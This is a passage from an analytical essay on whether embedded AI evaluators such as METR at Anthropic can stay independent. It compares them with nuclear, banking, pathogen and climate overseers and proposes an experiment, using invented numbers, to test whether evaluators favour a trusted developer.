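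A resident inspector, a bank supervisor and a METR employee at Anthropic may do similar daily work, since all three can question staff and look at systems that the public will never see. But the inspector works for an agency that can refuse a license, fine a company or order a plant to shut down. Bank supervisors also represent a government with legal power over the bank, and the bank cannot send them away over findings it dislikes.

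AI evaluators have none of these powers. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job. METR has six people inside Anthropic, whereas the two inspectors at a nuclear plant can call on an agency that had about 2,800 employees before its recent staff losses.

OpenAI chose to give outside evaluators access, whereas a power company must let nuclear inspectors in. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the four groups that OpenAI chose in November but says that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz also gives the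 company credit for going ahead when no one was forcing it to.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for, among other things, protection against retaliatory lawsuits, funding that continues after an unflattering report, and direct contact with company boards. Under its proposals, companies could redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets. Evaluators still have to ask for these protections, but government inspectors get several of them simply because they are government employees.

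AI evaluators have one advantage over bank supervisors, whose findings about individual banks are normally secret. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasizes that METR's staff can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company. Publicity can embarrass a company, warn its customers and give lawmakers a reason to act, but it may also change nothing. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) warns that the whole exercise "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in developers' decisions.

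Amodei accepts that voluntary access is not enough. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law whose main requirements would include evaluators inside companies. According to The Decoder, he has also called for a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft.

Legal powers would not solve the problem of closeness, though. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse and the power to close it, but let it keep running. The lenient bank regulators Kwak studied also had plenty of power.

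Governments can also weaken their own supervisors. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that recent policies have made it harder for American bank examiners to issue and escalate criticism. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop those policies because they could hinder efforts to address new dangers from AI. An AI agency with similar powers would face similar political disputes over how it could use them.

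### The four cases compared

| | Nuclear regulators | Pathogen reviewers | Climate scientists | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment or concern | Believed in nuclear power | Many valued research on viruses | Concern about warming | Concern about AI catastrophe; some also value AI |
| Whom they judged | Power companies | Other scientists | No applicant, only a natural hazard | A few AI companies |
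| Powers | Licenses, fines and shutdown orders | Advice on publication; approval of some federal funding | None over polluters | None in law; they can publish, subject to redactions |
| Who controlled the information | Mostly the companies | Applicants and the agencies that funded them | Mostly the scientists, with much of the data public | The companies |
| How errors came to light | Accidents and official inquiries | Leaks, records requests, audits and journalism | Later measurements and outside critics | So far, mostly disclosures by companies and testers |

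Like climate scientists, AI evaluators are concerned about the hazard they study, but they work in conditions closer to those of nuclear regulators. This weakens both the argument that evaluators will be alarmist and the argument that they will be too soft. Skeptics of climate science could rebuild the temperature record, as Richard Muller's team did. An AI evaluator who exaggerated or played down a finding based on confidential evidence would be harder to catch.

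Investigators of nuclear accidents had legal powers to obtain evidence. If an evaluator wrongly cleared an AI model today, the public would probably have to learn about it from the company, the evaluator, an employee who spoke out or the harm itself. A law that gave investigators access to evaluators' notes after a serious incident would help to fill this gap, even if evaluators gained no new powers.

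### Afraid of AI but trusting one developer

Both charges could be true of the same evaluator. Shared concern might lead an evaluator to overrate the chance that the AI industry will cause a catastrophe, and also to accept weak evidence that one company's model is safe because they regard that company as responsible. The worked example with invented numbers showed that fear and trust can combine in this way.

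The hypothesis needs a link between fear and trust. One possible link comes from Amodei, who argues that the danger depends largely on how carefully companies build AI and how societies govern it. He founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make the whole industry safer than it would otherwise be. Nobody knows how many evaluators accept this theory, but those who do have a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, and the reason is stronger the more they fear careless rivals.

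Fear of AI can also make people distrust, rather than favor, the developer that talks most about safety. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives," as Alexander recounts. The ControlAI adviser fears extinction and treats Anthropic as one more company in a dangerous race.

People like Coxon and the adviser may not become evaluators. Those who think all the companies are reckless will tend to prefer campaigning, while those who think at least one is acting in good faith will be more willing to work beside its staff. Evaluators as a group could then be both fearful and trusting, even though neither caused the other.

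The three precedents do little to test the hypothesis, because none of them had overseers who were known to fear an industry and admire one company in it. In the studies of reviewers, knowing a subject seemed to make people harsher, and ties to the authors seemed to make them kinder. An evaluator with deep knowledge of AI and friends at one company might therefore be hard on the industry and easy on that company without fearing the industry at all.

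METR's record is mixed evidence for the hypothesis. METR warns that humanity could lose control of AI, and it has accepted all of Anthropic's low ratings, which fits. But nobody has shown that its general warnings are stronger than the evidence warrants, and its reasons for accepting the ratings fit the hypothesis poorly. An evaluator that trusts a developer should be confident in things that depend on the developer's care, such as safeguards and training. Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and they would have had the same reason to clear an equally limited model from a company they distrusted.

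An experiment could test the hypothesis more directly. Researchers would first ask many evaluators how much they feared AI, then give them a fictional risk report containing ten planted errors. Half would be told that the report came from the developer they trusted most, and half that it came from a rival. Each evaluator would list the errors they found and estimate the chance that the model would cause serious harm. The table gives three possible sets of average estimates, using invented numbers.

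| What produces favoritism | Worried evaluators: rival | Worried evaluators: trusted developer | Unworried evaluators: rival | Unworried evaluators: trusted developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about AI | 9% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Something else, such as reputation | 9% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Nothing (no favoritism) | 9% | 9% | 3% | 3% |

Only the first result would support the hypothesis. In the second, both groups cut their estimates by two-thirds when they saw the trusted name, so fear raised the estimates but did not produce the favoritism. The third would be evidence against any favoritism.

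Even the first result would not prove bias, because a company's good record is a legitimate reason to think its model safer. The planted errors are a better measure of bias, because an arithmetic mistake is just as wrong in a trusted company's report as in a rival's. If worried evaluators found seven errors under the rival's name and four under the trusted company's, they would be giving the trusted company an easier review. If they found equally many under both names, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

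Real evaluations could also provide evidence against the hypothesis. It would be weakened if an evaluator publicly rated the trusted developer's risk as high and a rival's as lower on similar evidence, or if reviewers who share neither the fear nor the friendships reached equally lenient verdicts. Anthropic's work with Accenture could test the second possibility if Accenture and METR judged the same claim using the same material, although Accenture's commercial interests would complicate the comparison. Equal leniency toward every company that gave evaluators the same access would also weaken the hypothesis, since dependence on access would then be the simpler explanation.

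Comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic will need care. Bak-Coleman points out that Goodfire, one of the four groups that assess OpenAI, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. He found no public statement of whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Goodfire were harsher on OpenAI than METR is on Anthropic, the reason could be trust in Anthropic, money from Anthropic or a real difference between the two companies. METR takes no money from either company, so its reviews of the two would be a cleaner test if OpenAI gave it the same access as Anthropic does.
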